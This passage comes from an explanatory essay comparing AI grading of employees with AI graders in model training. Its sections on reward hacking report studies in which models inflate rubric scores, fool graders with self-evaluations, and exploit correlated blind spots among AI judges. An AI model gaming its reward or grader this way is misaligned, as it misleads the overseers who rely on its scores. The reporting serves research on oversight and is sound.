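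The last step, in which automated review brings in more work, is harder to establish. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (Xu, Medappa and Tunc, 2026) looks for this effect among open-source programmers on GitHub, a site where people develop software together. In February 2025 GitHub introduced Copilot Reviewer, an LLM that comments on pull requests and suggests fixes. A human maintainer of the project still decides whether to accept each change.

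The study covers 3,937 projects, mainly in Python, from March 2024 to February 2026. It compares 689 maintainers who began to get Copilot's help with 1,902 who didn't, and checks whether their workloads diverged afterward. On average, maintainers with the AI reviewer handled about 10 percent more pull requests, and each pull request had about 14 percent more review comments. The AI reviewer therefore doesn't seem to have reduced their workload.

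| | Submitted by people | Submitted by bots |
|---|---|---|
| **Average change in pull requests** | +8% | +5% |
| **Pattern over time** | Jumped in the first month, then fell below the comparison group | Rose steadily |
| **Change in lines added per pull request** | −14% | +4% |
| **Rate of acceptance with Copilot review, compared with pull requests without it** | 4% higher | 21.5% lower |

The last row shows how quickly pull requests were accepted. A higher rate means that an open pull request is more likely to be accepted at any given moment, so it typically waits less. With Copilot review, people's pull requests were accepted slightly faster and bots' more slowly. But both were compared with all pull requests that had no Copilot review, whether from people or bots, so bots' pull requests may be slow to be accepted with or without Copilot.

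Only 13 of the 119 bot accounts were AI agents, and they submitted 1.7 percent of all the pull requests. Most of the other bots followed fixed rules for routine jobs, such as scheduled maintenance. The steady rise of bots is therefore poor evidence that programmers were using AI to write code that an AI reviewer would like. It may have happened only because maintainers who automate one part of a project tend to automate others. The human submissions could also include AI-written code, which the study did not try to detect.

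Maintainers also chose when to start using the reviewer, and some may have started because they expected a busy month. The researchers left out each maintainer's first Copilot-reviewed pull request to reduce this problem, but that wouldn't remove a general rush of work. Contributors may also have had changes waiting and submitted them once they could get quick feedback. Either explanation would fit a jump that soon faded.

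People's submissions later fell below those of the comparison group. They should have stayed high if quick review kept attracting more work from people. Bots' submissions kept rising, but bots submitted far less than people did, so the total may not have stayed higher for long. The study is evidence of a short burst of submissions followed by a shift from people toward bots, but only weak evidence of a loop that keeps growing.

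Automated review may also fail to help reviewers keep up. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, surveyed 2,590 developers at a large software company that July and August. Developers who used AI for review did not report less difficulty keeping up with the volume of pull requests. The most overloaded developers may have been the most eager to try it, which would hide a real benefit. In separate interviews, reviewers attributed fatigue and shallow or skipped reviews to the size and number of AI-assisted changes, and to carelessness by the developers who submitted them. A few companies have stopped trying to keep people involved. StrongDM, for example, instructs its coding agents that humans must not review code, so no human reviewer can slow the loop.

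The same pressure could affect appraisals. The Next Web reports that some reorganised units at Meta have one head for 30 to 50 people, supported by human-resources staff and unspecified "AI systems". Even if people still decide the ratings, as Meta says they do, a manager with 50 staff can't read much of each person's work and will probably come to depend on summaries.

### Work as training data

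AI tools learn from recorded work, and workers then use those tools to produce more of it. The customer-support assistant that Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied was trained on agents' past conversations. Once agents send its drafts, newer conversations include text it wrote. If the vendor trains the next version on those conversations, that version will learn partly from its predecessor's output.

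In April 2026 Meta began a more direct attempt to turn work into training data. Its Model Capability Initiative recorded US employees' mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes on work-related apps and websites, and took occasional screenshots. According to The Decoder's *Meta tracks US employees' clicks and keystrokes to train AI agents*, the aim was to build agents that could do tasks such as choosing from a dropdown menu. Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data* quotes a memo by Andrew Bosworth, Meta's technology chief, about a future in which agents "primarily do the work" and employees direct and review them.

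Employees could not opt out at first, and more than 1,800 signed a petition against the programme. They worried about passwords, immigration documents and card details, and some feared they were helping to build their own replacements. In June Meta let them pause the tracking for up to 30 minutes at a time. Then an engineer discovered that people across the company could access the collected data, including private conversations, and Meta suspended the programme. It was still suspended two months later, according to Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026). Meta said participation would be optional if the programme returned.

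Meta's recording of work is well documented, but the rest of the loop isn't, because Meta has not said whether the data trained any model. At the launch, it said it would not use the data in performance reviews. The programme is evidence that employers want to train models on recorded work, but not that they reuse appraisals in this way.

The evidence on appraisal data comes from product descriptions. Google Cloud's call-scoring software learns from supervisors' corrections, and Rippling's Talent Signal used high performers' habits as its standard. Both designs could pass old judgments on to new AI graders, and the harm depends on how independent those judgments are of earlier AI scores. A supervisor who listens to the call can correct the grader's biases, but if supervisors usually accept the suggested score, the grader mostly learns from its own scores, recorded as human judgments.

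### When the target follows the output

An employer who sees output rise learns that workers can produce more, and may raise the target next time. Economists call this the ratchet effect because targets go up easily but rarely come back down.

Ana might instead get a bonus of $2 for every chat above her target, with each month's target set at the previous month's total. She handles 400 chats a month, and a new assistant would let her handle 460 with no extra effort. If she does so at once, she earns $120 in the first month and nothing afterwards. If she adds five chats a month instead, she earns $10 a month for a year, which also comes to $120, and she has spare time for most of the year. Her employer gets 330 fewer chats that year and may conclude that the assistant isn't much good.

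The ratchet can therefore stall its own loop, because a rising target would give workers a reason to hide what the tool can do. Many workers already hide their AI use for fear of what others will think.

Evidence that employers raise targets because of AI is limited. Philippine call-centre workers told the reporter Michael Beltran that their targets were rising, but their accounts don't show how much of the rise was due to AI rather than other pressures. Expectations in Amazon's warehouses can rise as workers get faster, but the speed gains there don't come from AI assistants. The software company that doubled its pull requests had set its target before the increase.

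When Meta employees asked about more time off in return for AI productivity gains, Bosworth called the question "very dumb" and said the gains should go into building more products (Stan, 2026, *Meta's CTO told employees to stop asking for more time off*). He was expressing the attitude behind a ratchet and describing what he expected of staff, but Stan does not report that any numerical target went up as a result.

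### When does a loop settle?

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo and colleagues, 2020) sets out a general theory of predictions whose use changes the behaviour they are meant to predict, and calls them performative. A grader trained on last year's transcripts is performative if agents change how they write because of its scores. If developers retrain the grader on the new transcripts to correct for this, agents then respond to the new version too.

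The process settles if it reaches a stable point, meaning a model that is still the best fit after people have responded to it. Retraining such a model would leave it unchanged. The theory guarantees that repeated retraining will reach a single stable point if

ε < γ/β

Here ε, the sensitivity, limits how far people's behaviour can shift for each unit of change in the model. γ measures how sharply the model's error curves upwards around its best setting. When γ is high, a small change in the data won't move that setting far. β limits how quickly the slope of the error can change when the data or the model shifts. The condition means that people's response to the model has to be weak compared with how strongly the data determines the model's best setting.

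In the last example, the employer resets the team's target each month to the average number of chats the team handled the month before. If the employer measures error as half the square of the gap between target and output, γ and β both equal 1, so the target is sure to settle when ε is below 1.

If the team's average is always 200 chats plus half the target, ε is 0.5. A target of 300 leads to an average of 350, which becomes the next target, followed by 375 and 387.5. Each increase is half the last, so the target levels off at 400. If the team instead always beats its target by 10 percent, ε is 1.1, and a target of 400 leads to 440, then 484, then 532. The target would rise forever if ε stayed at 1.1, but people run out of hours, so their response weakens and the target stops rising, perhaps at a pace nobody can comfortably sustain.

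If the condition fails, retraining may still settle, but this is no longer guaranteed. Sudden responses are a particular problem, and *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) describes a case in which behaviour jumps and no stable point exists.

Something similar could happen with a rubric. Suppose attentive agents tend to end a chat by asking whether the problem is solved, so the grader starts giving a point for it. Once everyone asks, the question no longer identifies attentive agents, so the retrained grader drops the point. All but the attentive agents then stop asking, and the next retraining brings the point back.

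A loop can settle without reaching a good outcome. In the style example, everyone ends up using AI style and nobody can gain by stopping, although nobody is better off than before. Perdomo and colleagues show that, under further conditions, the stable model is close to the most accurate one available. But *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example in which retraining settles on the model whose error is largest after people respond to it. Even an accurate model may only predict scores that have little to do with what the employer wants.

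AI assistance probably raises ε. An agent who once needed weeks to learn a grader's preferred way of writing can now get a chatbot to write that way with a one-sentence request. An employer could roughly estimate ε by changing the rubric for a few teams and measuring how much their replies change.

### What can slow a loop down

Adding outcome data to scores weakens the style loop. If half of each score came from something that style can't affect, such as whether the customer got into her account, and this half measured quality as well as the AI's rating does, the premium for AI style would fall from 0.5 to 0.25 standard deviations. The first adopter's chance of a bonus would fall from 49 to 39 percent.

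Meta's experience suggests that outcome data helps only if somebody acts on it. Its executives had explored cutting many teams by as much as 60 percent and giving much of their work to AI agents. Infrastructure teams reported warning signs about reliability as early as March 2026. On the night of 19 May, Zuckerberg called off planning for a second round of cuts in November, but the first round went ahead the next day and cut about 10 percent of the staff.

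By then internal data suggested the agents were not delivering the hoped-for gains, according to Reuters' *Mark Zuckerberg had a bold plan to replace Meta staff with AI* (2026). Employees were also in open revolt, and some investors were asking what the company had gained from its spending on AI. Reuters could not establish which of these, if any, changed Zuckerberg's mind. The best-known figures, which show code changes rising far faster than new features, appeared in an internal post in June, too late to have prompted the decision.

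Customers can slow these loops without relying on managers, because they can stop buying a product or decline to download it. They are probably better at slowing the volume loop than the style loop. A customer who gets a polite but useless reply may leave, but the employer won't necessarily know which reply was to blame, and the support agent will already have received points for it.

Competition between companies should also help, since a firm that keeps promoting the wrong people ought to do worse than its rivals. That could take years, however, and a rival with the same grader might make the same mistakes. Competition between workers, by contrast, makes the style loop spread, because each adopter gains at a colleague's expense.

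Cost is the best-documented limit on AI use, at least on heavy use, as Amazon and Uber found. But employees don't usually pay for the tokens, so cost restrains them only when their employer passes it on or caps their use. It will do little to slow the style loop, because restyling text is cheap.

Even when the tools are too cheap for cost to matter, an organisation can stop paying for the output. The open-source project cURL paid people who reported security flaws in its software until January 2026. It ended the payments after poor AI-generated reports took up much of its maintainers' attention and produced few usable findings.

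## How far does the comparison with AI models grading other models hold?

Feedback loops that may take years to develop among employees can develop fully in a single round of AI training, where one model grades another's answers many thousands of times. Developers can also pause the training to check how the grading has changed the answers, which employers can't easily do with their staff. AI training is therefore a good place to learn what happens when a model optimizes heavily for an AI grader's scores, though it is less certain that employees respond to a grader in the same way.

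### One training cycle

In the simplest case, a model grades by ranking several answers that another model wrote to the same question, or by picking the best one. Developers also use grades as the reward in training, so that a model gradually learns to write whatever scores well. And they use models to check work that is too plentiful or too difficult for people to check. Anthropic, for example, uses an automated reviewer based on its Claude models to check all proposed changes to its code, according to HotHardware's *Claude Is Rapidly Building Its Own AI Successor*.

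The grader in training can be a reward model, which learns from people's choices between pairs of answers and gives each new answer a number. It can also be an LLM with a written rubric, as in the experiments by Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. One cycle of rubric training works like this:

1. The developer takes a question, such as what to do about a sudden severe headache, and a rubric written for that question. Each criterion has a weight, which is positive for things the answer should contain and negative for things it should avoid.
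2. The model in training writes several answers.
3. The grader decides whether each answer meets each criterion. Software adds the weights of the good points present and the faults avoided, then divides by the total of all the weights, ignoring minus signs.
4. A training algorithm compares the answers' scores and adjusts the model so that it becomes more likely to write answers like the high-scoring ones.
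5. The cycle starts again with another question.

Suppose the headache rubric gives 5 points for recommending emergency care, 3 for listing warning signs, 2 for asking about medication and −2 for suggesting a drug without knowing the patient's history. If avoiding that fault counts as 2 points, an answer that does only the first two and avoids the fault gets (5 + 3 + 2)/12, or 0.83. This is much like the calculation behind Ana's 7/9.

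### When the score rises and the quality falls

AI researchers call it reward hacking when a model raises its reward without getting better at what the reward is meant to encourage. They had often noticed it, but measuring it was expensive because people had to judge so many answers. In 2022 Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI replaced the human judges with a large reward model, whose "gold" scores they treated as the true quality of an answer. They trained smaller graders to imitate its choices, then used only those smaller graders to select answers or train a model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* reports that the smaller graders' scores kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell.

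When the researchers simply picked the highest-scoring of *n* answers, the gold score closely followed this formula:

R = d(α − βd), where d = √(log n − (n − 1)/n)

R is the improvement over an answer picked at random, and d measures how far the selection moves the answers away from what the model would normally write. α reflects how much selection helps at first, and β how quickly the grader's flaws undo that help. With invented values of 1 for α and 0.25 for β, the formula gives these results:

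| Answers to choose from | d | True improvement |
|---|---|---|
| **1** | 0 | 0 |
| **10** | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| **147** | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| **1,000** | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| **60,000** | 3.16 | 0.66 |

Quality peaks at d = α/(2β), which is 2 here. The answer the grader scores highest out of 60,000 is then worse than the one it scores highest out of ten. The researchers chose the formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Training a model on the scores also made quality rise and then fall, following a slightly different formula. Quality fell less with larger graders and with graders trained on more examples.

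Random noise alone probably can't explain the fall. If a grader's score were just true quality plus ordinary random noise, higher-scoring answers would still be better on average, though the gap in quality would be smaller than the gap in scores. The OpenAI researchers think the fall happened mainly because selection and training produced answers unlike those the grader had learned from, and the grader scored these unfamiliar answers less accurately.

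The experiment used GPT-3 models, which are far weaker than today's. Its gold standard was also a model, so the experiment couldn't show how far the gold standard's judgments differed from what people want. But later work has found the same pattern elsewhere. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found it in training methods that don't use a separate reward model. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) found it with rubrics, using a stronger judge from another company's model family to measure quality. On one set of medical questions, the gap between the two judges' scores grew from 29 percent to as much as 44 percent. On research questions, the stronger judge's score fell 22 points from its peak.

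Mahmoud and colleagues studied which points a model gained unfairly. They trained a small model on medical and science questions, once with a weak grader and once with a strong one, and had three leading models check the results. The table shows the share of newly won rubric points that all three checkers rejected.

| | Weak grader | Strong grader |
|---|---|---|
| **Medical questions** | Rose from 39% to 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
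| **Science questions** | Rose from 63% to 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The most common mistake was to give credit for a two-part criterion when the answer met only one part. Both graders made the same kinds of mistakes in similar proportions, but the weak one made about seven times as many. Models can also exploit a grader more openly. Mahmoud and colleagues cite a 2025 project in which models fooled the grader by adding long evaluations of their own answers, much as an employee might with a glowing self-review.

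A better grader solved only part of the problem. On the medical questions, judges given the rubric preferred the answers from the model trained with the strong grader 86 percent of the time. Without the rubric, the same judges preferred the answers from before training 78 percent of the time. Training had made the answers more complete, but also less accurate and much wordier. About 90 percent of the rubrics' weight rewarded including something, and under 9 percent rewarded being correct or leaving something out. Each setting had only one training run, and the judges were also models, so the exact figures may not be reliable. But this imbalance in the rubrics should worry employers, because many customer-service criteria also reward including something, such as a greeting or an expression of empathy.

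### Two graders with the same blind spots

A developer might add a second grader to catch the first one's mistakes. This helps less if both graders make the same mistakes.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how similar models' mistakes are on multiple-choice questions. Two good models often agree simply because they are both right, so the measure counts only agreement beyond what their accuracy would produce by chance:

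similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two models each get 80 percent of four-option questions right. If their mistakes were unrelated, they would both be right 64 percent of the time and choose the same wrong option 1.3 percent of the time, for a chance agreement of 65.3 percent. If they actually agree on 79 percent of questions, their similarity is 0.39. (The full measure also takes into account the probability each model gives to every option.)

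Goel and colleagues then had nine models judge written answers by 39 models, without an answer key. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, accepted 71 percent of the answers from a much smaller Qwen model but only 67 percent of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On the multiple-choice version of the test, the small Qwen model got 41 percent right and the Llama model 51 percent. All nine judges tended to favour models that made mistakes similar to their own, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy, so the problem is wider than self-preference. A grader without an answer key must rely on its own knowledge, so it is likely to accept a wrong answer it would have given itself.

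In a comparison of 130 models on multiple-choice tests, more capable models made more similar mistakes. This is a correlation, and the models are now old. If it still holds, better models would be more accurate graders, but a second grader would be less useful as a check on the first.

The effect of shared mistakes is easy to calculate. Suppose each of two graders misses 20 of every 100 faulty answers, and the developer catches a faulty answer if either grader spots it. The share that both miss is p² + φp(1 − p), where p is each grader's miss rate (0.2) and φ is the correlation between their errors.

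| Correlation between errors | Faults both graders miss, out of 100 | Number of independent graders the pair is worth |
|---|---|---|
| **0 (unrelated)** | 4 | 2 |
| **0.39** | 10 | 1.44 |
| **0.60** | 14 | 1.25 |
| **1 (identical)** | 20 | 1 |

The correlations in the middle rows and the formula behind the last column come from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026). By that formula, *k* graders with an average correlation of φ are equivalent to k/(1 + (k − 1)φ) independent graders. Kohli had nine models from seven companies decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to 2.18 independent graders. The most similar pair, at 0.60, came from different companies, Anthropic and Google. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1 percent of the time, compared with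 about 0.02 percent if their errors had been independent.

The right answer in this test was the one most of 100 people had chosen, and some of the sentences were ambiguous, so a few of these errors may be reasonable disagreements. However, the nine models also counted as only about two independent judges on another task that had clear right answers. Kohli estimates that panels of people counted as roughly twice as many independent judges as the panel of models.

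In Ana's case, an AI grader might accept the assistant's advice to reset the password because the grader would have given the same advice. Ana's mistakes are probably less like the models', so she is a useful check on the assistant. But when she is right and both models are wrong, she may lose a point for disagreeing with them.

### AI developers as employers

Much of the code that AI developers' own employees submit is also written by AI. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have each reported that AI writes at least 75 percent of their new code, according to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026). Fortune reported in June 2026 that Anthropic's engineers were producing about eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025. Human review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude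 writes 80% of its own code*. Bodkin and colleagues quote an OpenAI researcher who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore."

At Anthropic, Claude therefore writes most of the code and also reviews it. The reviewer assesses the code, not the engineers, as at the software company that doubled its pull requests. The research on shared errors suggests that Claude would miss more of the mistakes in its own code than an equally skilled person would, but the size of the difference at Anthropic is unknown.

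Outsiders can't study these companies' private code, so Bodkin and colleagues looked at public GitHub projects from 224 organisations that work on AI. They compared early 2024, before AI agents commonly wrote code, with October 2025 to June 2026. Regular contributors' typical code output nearly tripled. The table shows how much human review the accepted pull requests received.

| | Reviewed by a person, early 2024 | Reviewed by a person, June 2026 | Comments per 1,000 lines, early 2024 | Comments per 1,000 lines, June 2026 |
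|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No AI use detected** | 77% | 79% | 3.96 | 1.82 |
| **AI use detected** | – | 71% | – | 1.44 |
| **Very high-volume accounts** | 49% | 20% | 1.8 | 0.8 |

People reviewed about as many pull requests from ordinary contributors as before, but left far fewer comments per line of code. By June 2026, the comment rate had fallen to 46 percent of its early-2024 level where the researchers detected no AI use, and to 36 percent where they did.

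Part of the decline in comments per line comes from longer pull requests. The published figures work out to about 1.45 comments per reviewed pull request in early 2024 and 1.1 in June 2026, with or without detected AI use. Over the same period, the average length rose from around 370 lines to 600 without detected AI use and 770 with it. Comments per pull request therefore fell by about a quarter, a smaller decline than in comments per line. Comments are also only a rough sign of attention, since a reviewer can read code carefully and say nothing.

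The comparison between AI and other code is weaker still. Bodkin and colleagues found traces of AI in 17 percent of pull requests at the end of the study, but many AI tools leave none, so the "no AI" row includes some AI-written code. The gap in review rates between the first two rows disappears when projects are weighted by their number of contributors. The high-volume row covers only 42 accounts, chosen for how much they submitted, not for using AI. In projects active throughout the study, these accounts' review rate fell only to about 40 percent. Public projects may also differ from the leading companies' private work.

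Bodkin and colleagues propose checking what people understand instead of how much they comment. In a comprehension audit, independent experts would pick a piece of work and ask the people responsible to explain it without AI help. If they couldn't, the company would have to pause any release that depended on that work. No developer has tried this yet.

### Contracts for people and rewards for models

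Economists and lawyers have long studied what happens when an employer can't specify everything it wants. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares a reward in AI training to an employment contract. Both leave things out, but shared norms fill many of the gaps in an employment contract, and institutions such as courts help with others. A support agent who has to close chats quickly doesn't need a clause telling her not to hang up on customers. A model in training gets no such help unless its developers find a way to provide it. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) calls this comparison mostly conceptual and turns a version of it into a mathematical problem.

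Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply Holmstrom and Milgrom's model of employees with several duties to AI. They prove that, under their assumptions, a model will put too little effort into any aspect of quality that the grader doesn't measure. They also give an index of how distorted the effort will be:

D = λ(r/w) + (1 − λ)

Here w is how much an aspect of the work really matters, r is its weight in the score, and λ is how far the score, rather than the real goal, drives behaviour. If all aspects are equally easy to improve, those with D above 1 get too much effort and those the grader ignores get too little.

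Suppose a rubric gives politeness twice the weight it deserves and ignores whether the diagnosis is right. For a conscientious agent with a λ of 0.2, D is 1.2 for politeness and 0.8 for diagnosis. With a λ of 0.9, the figures are 1.9 and 0.1. Professional norms can therefore greatly reduce distortion even if the rubric stays the same. Wang and Huang call reward hacking inevitable, but their proof shows only that some distortion is inevitable, and it could be very small.

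The basic comparison holds up well because both settings have an imperfect score, pressure to raise it and a grader with blind spots. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a judge's score as true quality plus bias plus noise, much like the sum behind Ana's and Ben's scores. But the pressure to raise the score works differently on people than on models.

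Employees care about their reputations, their colleagues and often the work itself, none of which depends entirely on the score. But employees who fear losing their jobs have a strong reason to chase a bad target, which can make gaming worse. Employees also have legal rights and can object, as staff at the Chinese medical-device company did before it halved their quota of AI queries. A model in training can't negotiate its rubric this way. A bad score can also reduce employees' pay or make them anxious, which matters even if the employer's results don't suffer.

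*Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) cites evidence from production systems that reward hacking learned in one setting can lead models to misbehave in others. The studies of padded AI use at work didn't test for a similar effect in employees.

A model in training makes far more attempts than a worker does. In Mahmoud's medical training, the model went through 12,519 questions five times, giving several answers to each. At 400 chats a month, Ana would need 13 years to get through all five rounds, even giving only one answer per question, so she is much less likely to stumble on an odd phrase that the grader overrates.

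AI assistance could remove some of this protection. If Ana asked a chatbot for ten drafts and had a copy of the grader pick the best, she would do on a small scale what the OpenAI researchers did with up to 60,000 answers. If a vendor trained the assistant on a rubric like the employer's, the assistant's drafts would already reflect thousands of attempts to score well.

### Which lessons carry over?

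Like AI developers, employers can keep a second measure of quality that doesn't affect anyone's reward. If the rewarded score rises and the second measure doesn't, something is probably wrong with the rewarded score. Employers can also test an AI grader on altered transcripts before using it, as Mayilvaghanan and colleagues did with 18 LLMs. Wang and Huang point out that developers can inspect a reward model in ways that are rarely possible with measures of human performance. An employer with an AI grader can inspect it in some of the same ways.

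The shape of the curve is a less reliable guide to employees' work. Sales at the medical-device company rose after the quota fell, which would fit an old target that was past the peak, but two targets are too few to trace a curve. Nothing suggests that employees' work follows the formula from 2022. Employers also have less room for error because they can't undo the habits their staff have learned, whereas developers can restore a version of a model saved before its quality fell. For example, the model trained with Mahmoud's weak grader peaked at step 200 on an outside medical test and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450, but its developers could go back to the earlier version.

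AI developers can also learn from Holmstrom and Milgrom, who recommend weaker incentives when a score leaves out important parts of a job. The closest equivalent in AI is to train less hard on an incomplete reward. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* tested a penalty that discourages a model from moving far from its original behaviour. The penalty worked much like stopping training early. It limited the damage but didn't produce better answers for the same amount of change in the model's behaviour.

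Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest the more ambitious approach of building AI that can fill gaps in its instructions as people do, using the norms around them. Employers already have staff who can do this. A rubric that is meant to list everything and deducts points when staff use their judgment could make them worse at it.

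## What makes scores harder to game and easier to challenge?

No rubric can list everything an employer wants, so employers need other protections against gaming. They can audit some of the work, give the score less weight or add evidence that is harder to manipulate. Workers need protection too, since a grader can misjudge someone who never tried to game it. These aims sometimes conflict, because what a worker learns about a grader to challenge one score could also help her game the next one.

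### Random audits

Suppose an employee can gain $200 by having a chatbot pad a report to please the AI grader. Her employer has people read a random share *p* of all reports, and they recognise the padding in a share *q* of the padded ones they read. If they catch her, she loses the $200 and an $800 bonus as well. With G for the gain and F for the penalty, padding doesn't pay if

pqF > (1 − pq)G

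Here that means *pq*, her chance of getting caught, must be above 20 percent. If the readers recognise every padded report, they need to read more than 20 percent of reports. If they recognise 60 percent, they need to read more than 33 percent. If they recognise 20 percent, even reading every report would only bring *pq* up to the threshold. AI tools probably lower *q*, because a chatbot's filler can look like careful work. An employer could estimate *q* by slipping some deliberately padded reports into the pile.

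Gaming is easier to deter when it takes many small steps. Suppose Ana has to pad 40 of her 400 monthly chats to gain the $200. A supervisor who reads 20 random chats and recognises 60 percent of the padding has about a 70 percent chance of catching her at least once. Reading just four would give about a 22 percent chance, which is enough to make the padding not worth the risk. A sample too small to rate an agent fairly can therefore still discourage gaming.

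Auditors also make mistakes. If they wrongly flag 2 percent of honest chats, an honest agent with 20 audited chats has a 33 percent chance of at least one false flag. One flag should therefore lead to a closer look rather than an $800 loss.

The formula assumes that people cheat whenever it pays. *Monitoring, Motivation, and Management* (Nagin, Rebitzer and colleagues, 2002) tested that assumption in a field experiment at telephone call centres, where the amount of monitoring varied. As the formula predicts, a significant fraction of employees took advantage of weaker monitoring. But a substantial proportion didn't respond to the change, and whether employees responded was related to how they felt the employer treated them in general.

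This suggests that audits are necessary for only some employees. It doesn't prove that good treatment makes people honest, since honest people might get on better with their employers. Still, an employer that treats everyone as a suspect risks losing some of the honesty it gets without paying for audits.

### Giving the score less weight

An employer can also reduce the incentive to game a score by giving it less weight, as the Chinese medical-device company in effect did when it halved its quota. In *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, Frankel and Kartik (2022) argue that a decision-maker should give manipulable data less weight than its accuracy seems to justify. Their argument covers banks that use credit scores and search engines that rank websites, and applies to appraisals in much the same way.

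In their model, a worker's score is her true quality plus some gaming. She games more when the score counts for more in the decision, and some workers are better at gaming than others. Gaming is a problem because workers do it by different amounts, for example when one worker has a better chatbot than another. If everyone gamed by the same amount, the employer could subtract that amount from every score.

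In a simple version of the model, true quality has a variance of 1 and is unrelated to skill at gaming. The average squared error in the employer's judgments is then

(1 − β)² + vβ⁴

Here β is the weight on the score and *v* measures how much workers differ in gaming. The first term is the error from underweighting real differences, and the second is the error from gaming. The table uses a *v* of 0.87, which comes close to Frankel and Kartik's example with weights of 1, 0.7 and 0.6.

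| Weight on the score | Weight the resulting scores would justify | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| **0 (score ignored)** | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| **1** | 0.53 | 0.87 |
| **0.7** | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| **0.6** | 0.76 | 0.27 |

An employer that chose the weight using data from before anyone had a reason to game the score would pick 1. Workers would then game the score, and the weight that fits the new scores would be only 0.53. If the employer kept adjusting, it could settle at 0.7, where the weight fits the scores workers produce in response to it. *Performative Prediction* describes this kind of stable point. The employer would do better at 0.6, though, because the reduction in gaming more than makes up for the information lost by giving the score less weight.

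Most of the improvement in this example comes from lowering the weight from 1 to 0.7. The last step, to 0.6, removes only about 9 percent of the remaining error and is also hard to stick to. When the weight is 0.6, the data seem to justify 0.76, so managers would have a reason every year to raise it, and the gaming would return if they did. A written bonus plan that fixes the weight in advance could help.

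The model treats everything workers do to raise their scores as worthless. In a real job, some of that effort is useful, and giving scores less weight would discourage it too. The case for giving scores little weight is therefore strongest where a score mostly reflects things an AI tool can easily add, such as polite phrases.

### Should the criteria be secret?

Vague criteria are another defence against gaming. In *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018) consider a worker with two tasks who knows which takes less effort, though her employer doesn't. She has a reason to concentrate on the easier task. If she dislikes risk, not knowing which task will earn more gives her a reason to do both.

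Suppose Ana has ten spare hours a month for checking facts or polishing tone, and finds polishing easier. If an hour of either earns her $25, she gets $250 however she divides her time, so she only polishes. Now suppose one task pays $40 an hour and the other $10, and her employer won't reveal which pays more until the month is over. If she only polishes, she gets either $400 or $100, but an even split guarantees $250. She might polish for seven hours and check facts for three, which would earn her either $310 or $190.

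Her effort is now better balanced, but her pay depends partly on luck. Ederer and colleagues find the same trade-off more generally, since opaque schemes put more risk on the worker for a given amount of effort. They also identify situations in which opaque schemes are still better than transparent ones. However, the employer must be able to measure both tasks. If its grader can't detect whether Ana checked the facts, keeping the pay rates secret won't make her check them.

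Ana knows what the two tasks are, but the British call-centre staff in Pannini and Benassi's study often had less information, because they couldn't see the scoring criteria and didn't know how to correct a low score. Like the freelancing platform's secret formula, this lack of information makes it harder for workers to improve, but they can still guess some of the rules.

A reasonable compromise is to publish the criteria but keep secret which chats the supervisor will audit. The employer could also vary the weights within published limits and reveal them afterwards. Workers would then know what counts as good work and could check their scores, but they couldn't safely neglect any part of the job. The published criteria would still help people who want to game the scores, so the employer would need the audits as well.

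### Outcomes, teams and work records

Some employers have responded to padded AI use by paying more attention to results. Duolingo, which makes a language-learning app, made AI use a performance measure in 2025 and later dropped it. Employees had complained that the measure encouraged using AI for its own sake, according to SHRM, an association for human-resources professionals. The chief executive, Luis von Ahn, now says that doing the job well matters most and that the company won't force people to use AI where it can't help. Dustin Snyder, a workforce consultant, similarly advises setting an outcome and letting people choose how to reach it.

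Outcomes are harder to fake than token counts, but they can be hard to measure for a whole company, and measuring one person's contribution is harder still. SHRM cites a survey of senior data and analytics leaders in which only 18 percent said their organisation was getting a high degree of measurable business value from AI.

Luck and the difficulty of the work also affect outcomes. Suppose a support team normally solves 90 percent of password problems and 60 percent of payroll problems. An agent who solves 65 percent of her payroll cases is doing well, but she looks worse than a colleague who solves 85 percent of his password cases. The employer could compare each agent with the usual rate for the same kind of problem. Otherwise agents have a reason to avoid customers with hard problems.

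Rewarding individuals by rank can also encourage misconduct. *The Effects of Wage Contracts on Workplace Misbehaviors* reports a field experiment with more than 80 call-centre workers and over 6,500 calls to donors. Paying workers by relative performance made them more productive than a fixed wage did, but it also caused considerable cheating and sabotage of colleagues. Daniel Zhao, chief economist at the job-review site Glassdoor, told SHRM that companies should hold competitions to find the best uses of AI. The experiment is a reason for caution about this suggestion. A one-day contest with a small prize is probably fairly harmless, but a permanent ranking that determines pay is closer to what the experiment tested.

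Team rewards remove the reason to sabotage a teammate, but they also weaken the incentive to work. If ten people share a bonus equally, each gets only a tenth of what her own work or gaming adds to it. In the earlier model of easy gaming, real work and gaming would both fall by 90 percent, so the score would contain the same proportion of each. Team rewards therefore need some other advantage, such as teammates who notice padding or a result that is easier to measure for the team than for one person. Teammates can also cheat together, like the Amazon worker and the friend who scanned items for him. Nor can an employer use a team score to decide which member to promote.

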